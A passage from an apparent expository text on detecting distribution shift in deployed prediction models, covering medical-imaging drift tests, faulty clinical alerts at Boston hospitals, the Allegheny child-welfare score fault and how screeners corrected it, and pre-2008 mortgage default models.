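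The shift in image quality is more worrying, because it lowers accuracy from 87% to 84%. Detecting that fall by counting errors would take roughly 825 photographs with a confirmed diagnosis, based on the sample-size formula used for the surgical patients, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and about the same power. The image test needs 100 new photographs, plus the 1,000 for training, but no diagnoses, which is an advantage where a diagnosis takes a specialist's time.

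These are extreme shifts, in which one subgroup replaces everyone else. The 2022 study also made digit 5 and hospital 3 more common by factors of 5, 10 and 100, and the later studies did the same with low-quality retinal photographs. In the 2023 follow-up, the test for distinguishing old images from new ones was reliable even at a factor of 5, while the other two tests did much worse. But about 40% of the photographs were low-quality to begin with. If the factor means that each of these was five times as likely to enter the sample, their share rose to about 77%, which is still a large change.

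In the 2024 study, Koch and colleagues also found that shifts towards small ethnic groups were easier to detect than a shift towards Latin American patients, who made up 70% of the original data. They suggest that a shift towards a rare subgroup resembles an out-of-distribution shift, which fits the arithmetic above. When the new photographs were too poor for anyone to interpret, and so truly unlike the old ones, the test needed only 100 images from each set for training and about 50 more for testing.

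### Which shifts do harm

A significant result in any of these tests shows that the inputs have changed, but the model may still work well. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's average AUC over 14 findings hardly changed. They also simulated a rise in the share of male patients. With 500 images in each set, the test never found a significant difference. With 4,000, it detected the change once the share had risen by 40%.

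To repair a model, developers also need to know what kind of shift has occurred. Correcting for a new disease rate when the cause is a new scanner may make the predictions worse. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, describes a way to distinguish the two without any new diagnoses. They found that a change in disease rate shows most clearly in the model's outputs, while a change of scanner or patient mix shows most clearly in general features of the images, so their program tests both. If it detects a shift, it estimates the new disease rate from the outputs and resamples the old, labelled images to match that rate. If the old and new images then no longer differ, it attributes the whole shift to the disease rate. If they still differ, some covariate shift must be present, and the program compares the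 outputs again to see whether the disease rate has changed as well.

With 500 images from chest X-ray, breast or retinal collections, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts. It identified 75% of shifts in which both the disease rate and the balance of men and women had changed. Images contain more information than an alert count, so the method can resolve some of the ambiguity left when a hospital only counts its alerts. But it assumes that every shift is a prevalence shift, a covariate shift or a mixture of the two. It can't recognise a concept shift, because detecting one requires outcomes.

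Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) look for harm more directly, with a method that works especially well when there are few new cases. They train several networks to agree with the model on the original data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new cases. If the networks disagree with the model much more on the new cases than on original cases left out of their training, then the original data don't determine the right predictions for the new cases, and the model's may be wrong. In a covariate shift, the method works without the new cases' outcomes. However, the networks can't disagree much on a subgroup that the original data cover well, so the method would probably miss some harmful changes in the mix of subgroups.

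Other researchers use outcomes to look for harm in particular subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a test that first checks whether performance has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, then identifies which variables explain the fall. Dolin and colleagues propose comparing the joint distribution of the inputs and whether each prediction was right, which can reveal a local decline that leaves the average unchanged. Where confirmed outcomes are scarce, they suggest tests that select the cases most worth confirming. Both approaches still need many cases, because a subgroup has fewer members than the whole population.

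### Cases that software can flag one at a time

ODIN's success with the unfamiliar 5s is good evidence against the argument that distribution shift is invisible in individual cases. When a shift brings in cases far outside the original data, software can flag most of them one by one, on the first day and without outcome data. Neither the doctor with four patients a month nor a test that needs 50 images can do this.

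In *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning*, Jones and Farrow (2025) propose putting such a check in front of a diagnostic model. Their program learns a boundary around the 569 patient records in a breast-tumour collection and flags any new record that falls outside it. They tested it on simulated patients whose tumour cells had nuclei larger or smaller than any in the collection. It flagged 99.7% of these records when they were tightly clustered and 91.5% when they were more spread out.

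Jones and Farrow placed the simulated patients around points beyond the edge of the data, so we can learn little about subgroup shift from the result. They also set the program to treat about 1% of the original records as outliers, so a clinic should expect roughly one flag per 100 patients even if nothing has changed. A single flag could indicate a wider problem, as they suggest, but it is a poor reason to distrust the model. It is still a good reason to be careful with that patient's prediction.

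*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that researchers underestimate these detectors by testing only whether they can spot a new kind of object, such as a letter among digits. It says they could also detect subtle changes that leave an image's meaning intact. This seems right for a change that affects every image, such as a scratched lens, because each image then carries some trace of the problem. But if only the proportions of familiar kinds of image change, individual images may carry no such trace.

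Detectors can also miss images that are obviously strange. *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other, because its uncertainty between the two classes doesn't measure how unfamiliar the image is. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports tests of 40 detectors on seven sets of medical and industrial images. How well they detected a foreign mark in an image varied with the mark's colour, especially for detectors that rely on a network's internal features. A hospital that tested a detector on marks of one colour could misjudge how well it would detect marks of another colour.

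Another option is abstention, in which a model hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is low. This assumes that most of its errors are among its less confident predictions. *Failure detection in medical image classification* (2022) compared methods of finding a model's errors on familiar kinds of images, and no advanced method consistently beat the network's plain confidence score. Abstention can prevent harm to individual patients even if nobody notices the shift. It fails when the model is confidently wrong, as it can be after a concept shift. If poorer images make the model less confident, it will hand over more cases, and a clinic that counts them may discover the shift even though each case looks like an ordinary difficult one.

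Sometimes one patient supplies enough data for a population test. Laboratories often take many measurements from a single specimen, and *Thinking in Groups* (2024) uses permutation tests to compare such a group with the original data. This can reveal that a specimen is unusual even when each measurement closely resembles familiar ones. The same kind of check might work on a tissue slide, which contains thousands of small images, if the test accounts for normal differences between patients. A loan application or a single risk score doesn't contain that many measurements.

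## Four faulty hospital alerts: two that users reported and two that they did not

Tests of what software can detect in images don't show what doctors notice during a working day. Four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston offer some evidence of that, because they occurred in one record system, with the same users and the same ways of reporting a problem. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs all four. Users reported two of them almost at once. The other two lasted more than two years each, and there is no sign that any user reported them.

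The faults affected alerts, which are reminders that appear in a patient's record when certain conditions hold. Staff wrote the rules behind these alerts by hand. The rules were not prediction models learned from data, which should have made the faults easier to notice. If a patient meets all the conditions and no alert appears, that one case proves the rule is broken, whereas no single case can prove that a 10% risk estimate is wrong.

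The comparison is still useful because rules and learned models both take coded entries as inputs, often from other systems. Suppose a hospital gives a drug a new code. A rule that matches only the old code will treat patients on that drug as if they weren't taking it, and so will a learned model that has the drug among its inputs. In distribution shift terms, P(X) changes because the old code becomes rarer, and P(Y | X) changes because the patients without the old code now include some who take the drug.

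Two of the four faults came from changed inputs. The other two came from an edit to a rule and a software upgrade, so they are evidence about what users notice, not about distribution shift.

### Two alerts that stopped

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule, which still matched only code 40.

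The alert kept working for patients already on amiodarone because their records still had code 40. Patients who started the drug later had code 7099, but they weren't due an alert until they had taken it for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, alerts slowly became rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

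In February 2013, one of the researchers happened to choose this alert as an example while demonstrating the record system. It failed to appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for growth over time and lower counts at weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, which left 9,774 missing. Fewer patients than that were affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

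If the expected alerts were spread evenly, there would have been about 850 a month. The missing alerts all fall in the last 27 of the 39 months, so roughly 40% of the alerts expected in those months were missing. A doctor who normally averaged one a month would have seen about seven a year instead of 12. In about 9% of normal years, she would see seven or fewer by chance.

After this discovery, the team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. The graph that stood out immediately was for an alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, in a state whose law requires regular lead testing of children. The count had dropped abruptly in 2009, fallen to zero, and recovered abruptly in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout.

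Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which values should match. Both conditions were always false, so the alert could never appear. The researchers suspect that a staff member meant to edit a different rule. Over 850 days, about 176,708 alerts were missing, or 208 a day, though again many would have been repeats for the same child.

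Somebody later removed the two conditions, also without recording the change. That person may have noticed the fault, but the people responsible for the alerts learned of it only from the graph, more than a year after it had ended.

### Two alerts that fired too often

The upgrade fault began with a cleanup of the program that processed reminders. A new command was meant to prevent clashes between variables with the same name, and nobody expected it to affect the alerts, but reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders for mammograms, Pap smears, cholesterol screening and several drugs. Across all alerts, the system produced 1,240,017 reminders, compared with the 380,835 that the model predicted. Many users reported the problem immediately, and staff fixed it within a few days.

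The antiplatelet alert suggested drugs such as aspirin, which make blood less likely to clot, for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. The rule relied on a separate classification service to recognise these drugs. After a server restart in 2012, a database problem caused this service to return no drugs in the antiplatelet classes. The alert then appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with the 24,751 the model predicted.

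| Fault | How long it lasted | Missing or excess alerts | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | 39 months | 9,774 missing | A demonstration that failed |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 missing | A graph of alert counts |
| Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 excess | Users' reports |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 excess | Users' reports |

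### Absurd alerts and missing alerts

A working system practically never recommends a mammogram for a baby boy, so one such reminder is almost proof of a fault. A doctor doesn't need to know how often the alert usually appears or what happened to other patients. The antiplatelet alert was nearly as easy to recognize as wrong, because a doctor could see aspirin on the patient's drug list.

When an alert fails to appear, a doctor has nothing to refute. Most patients don't need a thyroid test on a given day, so she would usually see no alert even if the rule were working. To recognise the fault, she would have to remember the rule, check when the patient started amiodarone and look up the last thyroid test, which is the work the alert was meant to save her.

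Four faults are too few to prove this explanation. The faults that users reported were also much larger, so their size may be why users noticed them. The antiplatelet alert produced over 3,600 excess reminders a day, while the lead alert lost about 208.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital that used an outside service to judge whether doctors' orders for scans were appropriate. A connection fault blocked the service's replies for four days, and the alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained, and the hospital learned of the fault from an automatic monitor that tracked the number of alerts.

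An excess of alerts can also escape notice if each one looks reasonable. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of alerts at Oregon Health and Science University. One alert, like the antiplatelet alert in Boston, concerned drugs for coronary artery disease. In October 2010, someone lengthened the list of drugs that suppressed it, which should have made it rarer. Instead, it at least doubled from about 200 a month, and neither users nor analysts noticed. The researchers never found out why it increased. An extra 200 alerts a month across a whole hospital would add very few to any one doctor's day.

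So noticing a fault depends on a single output contradicting something the reviewer can see. This makes faulty risk estimates hard to notice. Wright, Ai and colleagues describe a record system that switched its internal unit of weight from pounds to kilograms, which made rules that used weight fire incorrectly. A learned model given the same input would treat a 70-kilogram adult as weighing 70 pounds. It would still produce a percentage, perhaps 12% instead of 9%, and a doctor would have little reason to question it.

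Learned models can also fail noticeably, as a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan did in 2020. But a model that always returns a number between 0% and 100% has fewer ways to be obviously wrong than a rule that can recommend a Pap smear for a boy.

### Knowing the patient without seeing the inputs

In the thyroid case, a doctor could find every relevant medical fact, including the drug, its start date and the date of the last test. But she couldn't see that the rule was receiving code 7099. The code was internal, so the drug's name on her screen presumably looked the same as before. A reviewer can have more information about a patient than a model receives and still not know that the model is receiving the wrong data.

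This kind of fault, in which nobody had added new codes or terms to a rule, accounted for 10 of the 68 faults that Wright, Ai and colleagues collected from 14 American sites. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults that involved the codes for how a drug enters the body. Some triggered alerts that should not have appeared, and others blocked necessary ones.

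An analyst found one fault in the larger collection through the inputs. A medical centre had an alert for patients on carbamazepine, a drug whose level in the blood needs checking. The rule listed the drug's brands but omitted a new one, Equetro. While reviewing prescriptions, the analyst noticed a sudden dip in an older brand, Tegretol-XR, and found that doctors had switched to Equetro. A single prescription for Equetro would have looked normal. The analyst noticed the change because the data covered many patients, and knew what it meant because the rule listed the older brand.

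Even specialists with full access may struggle to work out what a rule was doing in the past. For the lead alert, the official change log had no entry after 2006. Wright and colleagues then found a little-known automatic log, which showed that someone had edited the rule, but a software problem made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the edits. They finally had the hospital restore old backup tapes and compared the rule before and during the fault.

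Doctors could tell that the antiplatelet alerts were wrong, but not that a restarted server had emptied a list of drugs. Even with users' reports, staff took several weeks to trace the cause, because the rule itself was correct and the problem lay in a separate system. Someone who can open the raw records behind an output may do better, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did.

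### What hospitals know about their own faults

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software at American hospitals. Of the 29 who answered, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one alert fault, and 19 said such faults occurred about once a year or more often. The survey went to a professional mailing list, so these hospitals may not be typical.

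The officers could name more than one way they had found faults. The most common was reports from users, which 24 of the 29 named. Fourteen had noticed a fault while using the system themselves, nine had found faults through ongoing tests, and six had found them through reports on how the alerts were performing.

The survey could count only faults that somebody had found, so it can overstate the share that users catch. Suppose a hospital has 20 faults, ten loud and ten silent. Users report nine of the loud ones, and staff happen to find one of the silent ones. Users have then found 90% of the known faults but only 45% of all the faults. The officers seem to have been aware of this problem. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would prevent or catch every fault before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

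The larger collection has the same weakness, which Wright, Ai and colleagues tried to reduce. Their interviews and surveys could find only faults people already knew about, so they also searched the alert counts of four organisations and the comments doctors at one site had typed when overriding alerts. Users had reported 37 of the 68 faults, or 54%. The researchers found another 22 by reviewing counts and comments, and without those the users' share would have been 80%.

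The Oregon study comes closer to a fair count, because the researchers searched all 226 active alerts in their chosen category, whether or not anyone had complained. They confirmed four faults, none of which users or analysts had noticed. In three, alerts had stopped or almost stopped. An influenza vaccination alert, for example, stayed off for two whole winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.

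Zero out of four probably understates how well users catch faults, because an obvious fault that users reported and staff repaired within days might barely show on a graph covering five years. The researchers found nine other odd patterns that they could neither explain nor rule out as faults. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that users catch nearly every fault.

Users' reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. In Boston, Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about faults that safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

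### Finding faults by counting alerts

Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether control charts could find faults from the alert counts alone. A chart signalled a problem if, for example, one count was more than three standard deviations from the alert's average or eight counts in a row were on the same side of it.

The charts could be used for 154 of the 226 alerts, since the others had no sufficiently stable history. An expert inspecting the graphs by eye had picked out 19 of those 154 as odd, and the charts flagged 18 of them. They also flagged 44 that the expert considered normal. Measured against this one person's judgment, the charts had a sensitivity of 95%, but only 29% of their flags agreed with the expert. The researchers confirmed faults in only three of the 62 flagged alerts, though some of the unexplained patterns may also have been faults.

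In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the Boston alerts with six statistical models. Some look for a date when the typical count changes, while others predict each count from earlier ones and flag counts far from the prediction. Five models detected both the lead fault and a fault in a vaccination alert. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, detected the thyroid fault.

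The thyroid fault was probably harder to detect because it developed slowly. If the loss grew steadily after the first year, each month had about 27 fewer alerts than the month before. A monthly count of 850 would vary by about 29 through chance alone, and by more if alerts for the same patient came in clusters. The decline would be obvious over a year, but the count did not collapse on any single date. A hospital that relied on one model could therefore have missed one of the two faults that users did not report. The test also used known faults, which are easier to detect than new ones are to find without too many false alarms.

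Counting alerts also misses faults that don't change how many appear. In the collection of 68, 14 alerts appeared at the right times but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and three only slowed the record system down. Doctors' comments can help reveal faults like these. In one emergency department, doctors often overrode an alert about insulin with comments such as "Patient already received insulin." Each doctor had corrected only one output, but a researcher who read the comments together saw signs of an error in the rule, which was missing some earlier doses.

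*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Its software hadn't changed, but it began firing much more often in April, around the time the clinic ended its COVID-19 rule requiring masks everywhere and began requiring them only around high-risk patients.

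Technical staff found that the rule had no errors and had not changed. Interviews suggested that the new masking policy was one of several causes. This case resembles distribution shift more closely than any of the Boston faults do, because the same rule was now operating under different conditions. The clinic's panel of more than 30 experts was not familiar with the alert before seeing the graph. But the search covered only alerts that had appeared and that staff had overridden, so it could not have found one that had stopped appearing.

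Once a hospital suspects a fault, individual cases become useful for finding its cause. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight faults in a single alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The researchers monitored how often the alert fired, but they traced the causes mainly through doctors' feedback and reviews of individual patients' charts.

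## The Allegheny child-welfare score: wrong scores corrected case by case

Call screeners at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hear the caller's concerns, look up the family in the county's records and decide with their supervisors whether to "screen in" the referral, which means sending it for investigation. Since August 2016 they have also seen a risk score from a prediction model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Until February 2019, many of these scores were wrong. The screeners didn't know this, yet their decisions matched the correct scores, which they never saw, better than the scores they were shown. This is some of the best evidence that a professional who reviews one case at a time can protect people from a faulty model.

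### The tool and its fault

The first version of the tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that a court would place a child outside the home within two years, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the child. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score on the referral. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", though a screener could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

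According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the tool collected its inputs by querying the county's databases during each referral, and some of these queries wrongly returned zero. A parent with several earlier referrals could therefore count as having none. This was a distribution shift from the start, because the model was trained on complete records but received records with false zeros.

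Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper with the same main title, compare the scores that screeners saw with scores recalculated later from corrected inputs. Across 10,946 referrals, they found that the shown score was too low in 53%, right in 22% and too high in 24%. Not every difference came from the fault, since information about a family can change after the call. Most differences were small, with only about 10% larger than five points, but small errors could matter near the threshold of 18. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had the mandatory label, 1,958 (69%) appeared without it.

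### What the screeners did

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out referrals without a score and those where the screener had no choice, such as allegations of abuse that the law requires the county to investigate.

The researchers first checked whether the screeners were using the tool. The overall share of referrals sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, but among referrals with a correct placement score of at least 18, it rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. The tool therefore seems to have changed some decisions.

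Among referrals with shown scores between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. If screeners had relied on the shown score alone, the two shares would have been about equal. Screeners also sent the highest-risk referrals for investigation about equally often whether the shown score was right or more than 12 points too low.

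The investigations suggest that these decisions were good. After a referral is screened in, other staff, who can't see the score (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019), visit the family and decide whether to offer services. Among investigated families with shown scores of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but only 15% of the others. However, these outcomes exist only for families that screeners chose to investigate. Because of these selective labels, nobody can tell from the data how many children the screeners wrongly left without an investigation.

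The evidence about the mandatory label is weaker. Screeners sent 66% of all referrals with the label for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this to suggest that screeners could recognise a wrong label. But Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 wrongly labelled referrals in their slightly smaller sample. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval around 57% runs from about 42% to 72%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

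Fogliato and colleagues also found signs that the label led screeners to investigate some families unnecessarily. Wrongly labelled referrals were more likely to be screened in than similar referrals without the label, and less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the paper's standard for statistical significance. Both papers could be right, since a wrong label might increase investigations, but by less than a correct one does.

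### Independent information

The screeners had information about each family that didn't come from the tool. They knew the current allegation from hearing the call or reading the report, and the first version of the tool did not use the allegation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019). They could also open the family's raw records, which still listed an earlier referral that the live query had missed. They had time to read them, because a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes. Many had also made the same decisions for years without a score.

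The doctors in Boston could also have looked up the facts behind the missing thyroid alerts, but the screeners already read the family's history as part of their job. Access to independent information helps only if the reviewer uses it to form a judgment.

The order of the work probably helped too, because the tool produced a score only after the screener had entered the details of the referral. In a survey during the tool's first months, more than 60% of screeners said that they rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score. Some had already done their searches. Others saw no need because they assumed the score was based on the same data, which was reasonable but often untrue during the fault.

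A screener could correct a score without realising that it was wrong. Suppose she reads about three earlier investigations, concludes that the children are in danger and then sees a score of 9. If she trusts her own judgment more than the score, she recommends an investigation. She may think the score is lower than she expected because the model gives less weight to old investigations than she does, or because the caller told her something that isn't in the model's data.

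The screeners seem to have given the score limited weight. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared referrals with similar allegations and family details, and found that a referral with a score of 20 was only about 15 percentage points more likely to be screened in than one with a score of 1. Even before the tool existed, screeners were more likely to investigate referrals that it would have given high scores. Fogliato and colleagues report that the correlation between the correct score and the screen-in rate was 0.90 in that period and 0.98 once the tool was in use.

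So part of the protection came from screeners' reluctance to follow the tool. The county had reservations about this reluctance. In 2019 it was considering stronger measures to make decisions on very high and very low scores follow the model more closely, and the second version of the tool already recommended screening out low-risk referrals by default. Such measures may improve decisions when the scores are right, but they would also make wrong scores more harmful.

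### Correcting decisions without finding the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues do not claim that the screeners discovered the fault. They suggest that screeners might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs, since someone who had just read about three investigations might have questioned an input of zero. But they warn that screeners might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records.

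Fogliato and colleagues say that the county discovered the fault, but not how. Cheng and Chouldechova say that the screeners did not know about it, and date the repair to 1 February 2019. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions*, from April 2019, discuss the tool's technical problems at length but do not identify this fault or say when or how anyone found it.

The county describes a problem that may have caused the wrong scores, though it does not connect the two. Some of the tool's queries looked for data in the final database tables, but during a call the data were normally still in temporary ones, so a query could find nothing and return zero. Before the launch, researchers had tested the tool by scoring the same historical cases on two computer systems. If this was the cause, the test would not have revealed it, because the historical records were already complete.

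In the survey, which the county's evaluators ran in September 2016 and again in February 2017, nearly three-quarters of the screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, checking the available data or contacting technical staff. The repair came almost two years after the second survey. The screeners' reports may have contributed to the discovery, though this isn't stated in any of these accounts.

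An odd score had many possible explanations. The model could have worked properly and still missed something the caller said, or the score could have been affected by one of the early problems with duplicate or missing client numbers, which the county fixed in November 2016. Each screener also saw many wrong scores without a correct one to compare them with. The 11 most experienced screeners in Cheng and Chouldechova's data each handled about 29 referrals a month. If 77% of the scores were wrong, as in Fogliato and colleagues' sample, each saw about 22 wrong scores a month.

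Counting zeros would have revealed the fault much faster. Suppose half of the families in the original data had a certain kind of record, but the live queries found one for only a quarter. By the 20-to-1 calculation used for the surgical patients, an analyst would need about 23 referrals to detect the difference. The county received 15,768 referrals in 2017, about 43 a day, so 23 would have arrived in less than a day. No single zero would have looked suspicious, because many families really have no such record.

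The tool also went through a more ordinary distribution shift, which analysts did notice. The definitions of mental-health and other behavioural diagnoses had changed since the county collected the original data, so some inputs became much more or less common. The county dropped most of these inputs from the second version. It admitted that its first quality checks were inadequate, and began building a program to flag when an input's values change significantly. It also gave screeners a way to report scores that seem wrong, which could reveal a wider problem if someone examines the reports together.

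During the fault, screeners investigated referrals involving black children 3.5 percentage points more often than referrals involving white children with the same shown score. Much of this gap came from screeners correcting the scores, which were more often too low for black children and more often too high for white children. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. They don't claim that this rules out every effect of race, but someone who examined only the shown scores and the decisions could have mistaken these corrections for racial bias among the screeners.

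### Limits of the comparison

A false zero can occur only where the true value isn't zero, so families with long records were more exposed to the fault, and it can't be treated as a random experiment. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they couldn't work out what scores it would have produced for earlier referrals.

The affected families also seem to have been in more danger than their correct scores suggested. Among referrals with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of being accepted for services or having an earlier case reopened. Screeners may have been responding to signs of danger that even a correct score would have missed. This supports the view that they used other information, but it also makes it impossible to tell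 how much harm the fault would have done without the screeners.

A decision that matches the correct score can still be wrong, because the score is only a model's estimate. The county reports that the first version had an AUC of 0.70 for placements, well short of a perfect ranking. The later decisions about services are therefore important evidence.

Screeners had more trouble correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. In Cheng and Chouldechova's comparison, they were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if its score was too low than if the same score was correct, but only 4 points less likely if it was too high. A record of serious neglect can show that a low score is wrong, but a screener who finds nothing alarming may worry that she has missed something. Screeners may also prefer an unnecessary investigation to leaving a child in danger.

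The kind of error also mattered, because the correct information still existed in another system that the screeners could open. After a concept shift, such as the arrival of a more dangerous drug in the county, the records would have been accurate, but a screener's judgment might have been as out of date as the model.

### Screeners who started after the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never worked without the tool could correct its scores as well as those who had. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Junior screeners had started after it was introduced and had handled at least 300. The rest were mostly temporary staff.

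| Group | Screeners | Extra chance of investigation when the score was too low | Extra chance of investigation for each point of the shown score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 14 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Junior | 16 | 15 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Temporary | 49 | 14 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |

The first comparison covers referrals without the mandatory label, and both comparisons allow for differences in the allegations and the families. Junior screeners corrected scores that were too low about as well as senior ones, which suggests that experience from before the tool mattered less than access to the call and the records. But junior screeners' decisions followed the score somewhat more closely, and at a typical score of 13, the share of referrals they sent for investigation was about six percentage points lower than for senior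 screeners.

Cheng and Chouldechova can't say which group made better decisions, because they had no reliable record of which children were maltreated. They also can't rule out that supervisors gave the more worrying cases to senior screeners for reasons missing from the data. They still advise agencies to train new staff in ways that preserve the knowledge of experienced colleagues.

The comparison of wrong and correct scores ends in July 2018, when every junior screener had worked in the office for less than two years, alongside people who had learned the job without a score. The county still uses the tool, which it describes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as a support for professional judgment. As experienced staff leave, fewer screeners will remember working without it, and the results from 2016 to 2018 may not apply once everyone in the office has always had a score.

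## Mortgage default models before 2008: what a loan file leaves out

The Allegheny screeners could correct faulty scores because they had information about a family that the model lacked. Loan officers at American mortgage lenders once had similar information about their borrowers. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders seem to have stopped collecting it, and a default model fitted to older loans would have badly underestimated the risk of new ones. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) estimates the size of that error.

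### Why lenders stopped asking

Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, which a third party can verify, from soft information, which is difficult to document or verify. Hard information includes a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information includes a loan officer's suspicion that the borrower may soon lose a job, or that an appraiser has exaggerated the home's value. Collecting soft information takes time. Liu describes officers at a Chinese small-business lender who gather it partly by telephone.

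A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to ask questions about the borrower. Securitization weakens that reason, because the lender sells the loan to investors, who bear the loss. The investors can check the credit score but not the loan officer's impression of the borrower, so they pay the same for any two loans with the same recorded facts. A lender that expects to sell both loans gains nothing by finding out which borrower is riskier. In the subprime market, which serves mainly people with recent credit problems, the share of new loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

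Researchers can't observe soft information, so Rajan and colleagues looked for traces of it in interest rates. A lender that uses it will charge different rates to borrowers who look the same on paper. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and 50% by 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where an officer's judgment should matter most. If lenders had simply become willing to accept riskier borrowers, rates at a given score should have spread out instead. This indirect evidence fits the theory well.

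### A model fitted to the loans of 1997 to 2000

To see how this affected predictions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, the traditional kind of default model, to 267,511 subprime home-purchase loans from 1997 to 2000. The model estimated the chance of default within 24 months from inputs that included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets. The researchers then applied it, unchanged, to about 2.6 million loans from the next six years.

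| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.3 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.3 |

Between 2001 and 2003, the default rate fell while the model's predictions got worse. The new loans looked safer on paper (the average credit score rose from 611 to 637), so the model predicted a much larger fall in defaults than occurred. Someone who watched only the default rate would have thought things were improving.

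The errors were largest for the borrowers about whom soft information is most useful. Among 2006 loans, the error was about eight percentage points larger when the credit score was 70 points lower, and it was also larger for loans with higher loan-to-value ratios. In a separate test, the researchers refitted the model for each year on all earlier loans. It still underestimated defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 percentage points among borrowers with little or no documentation, compared with 9.8 points among those with full documentation. For 2001 and 2002 loans, the errors for the two groups did not differ significantly.

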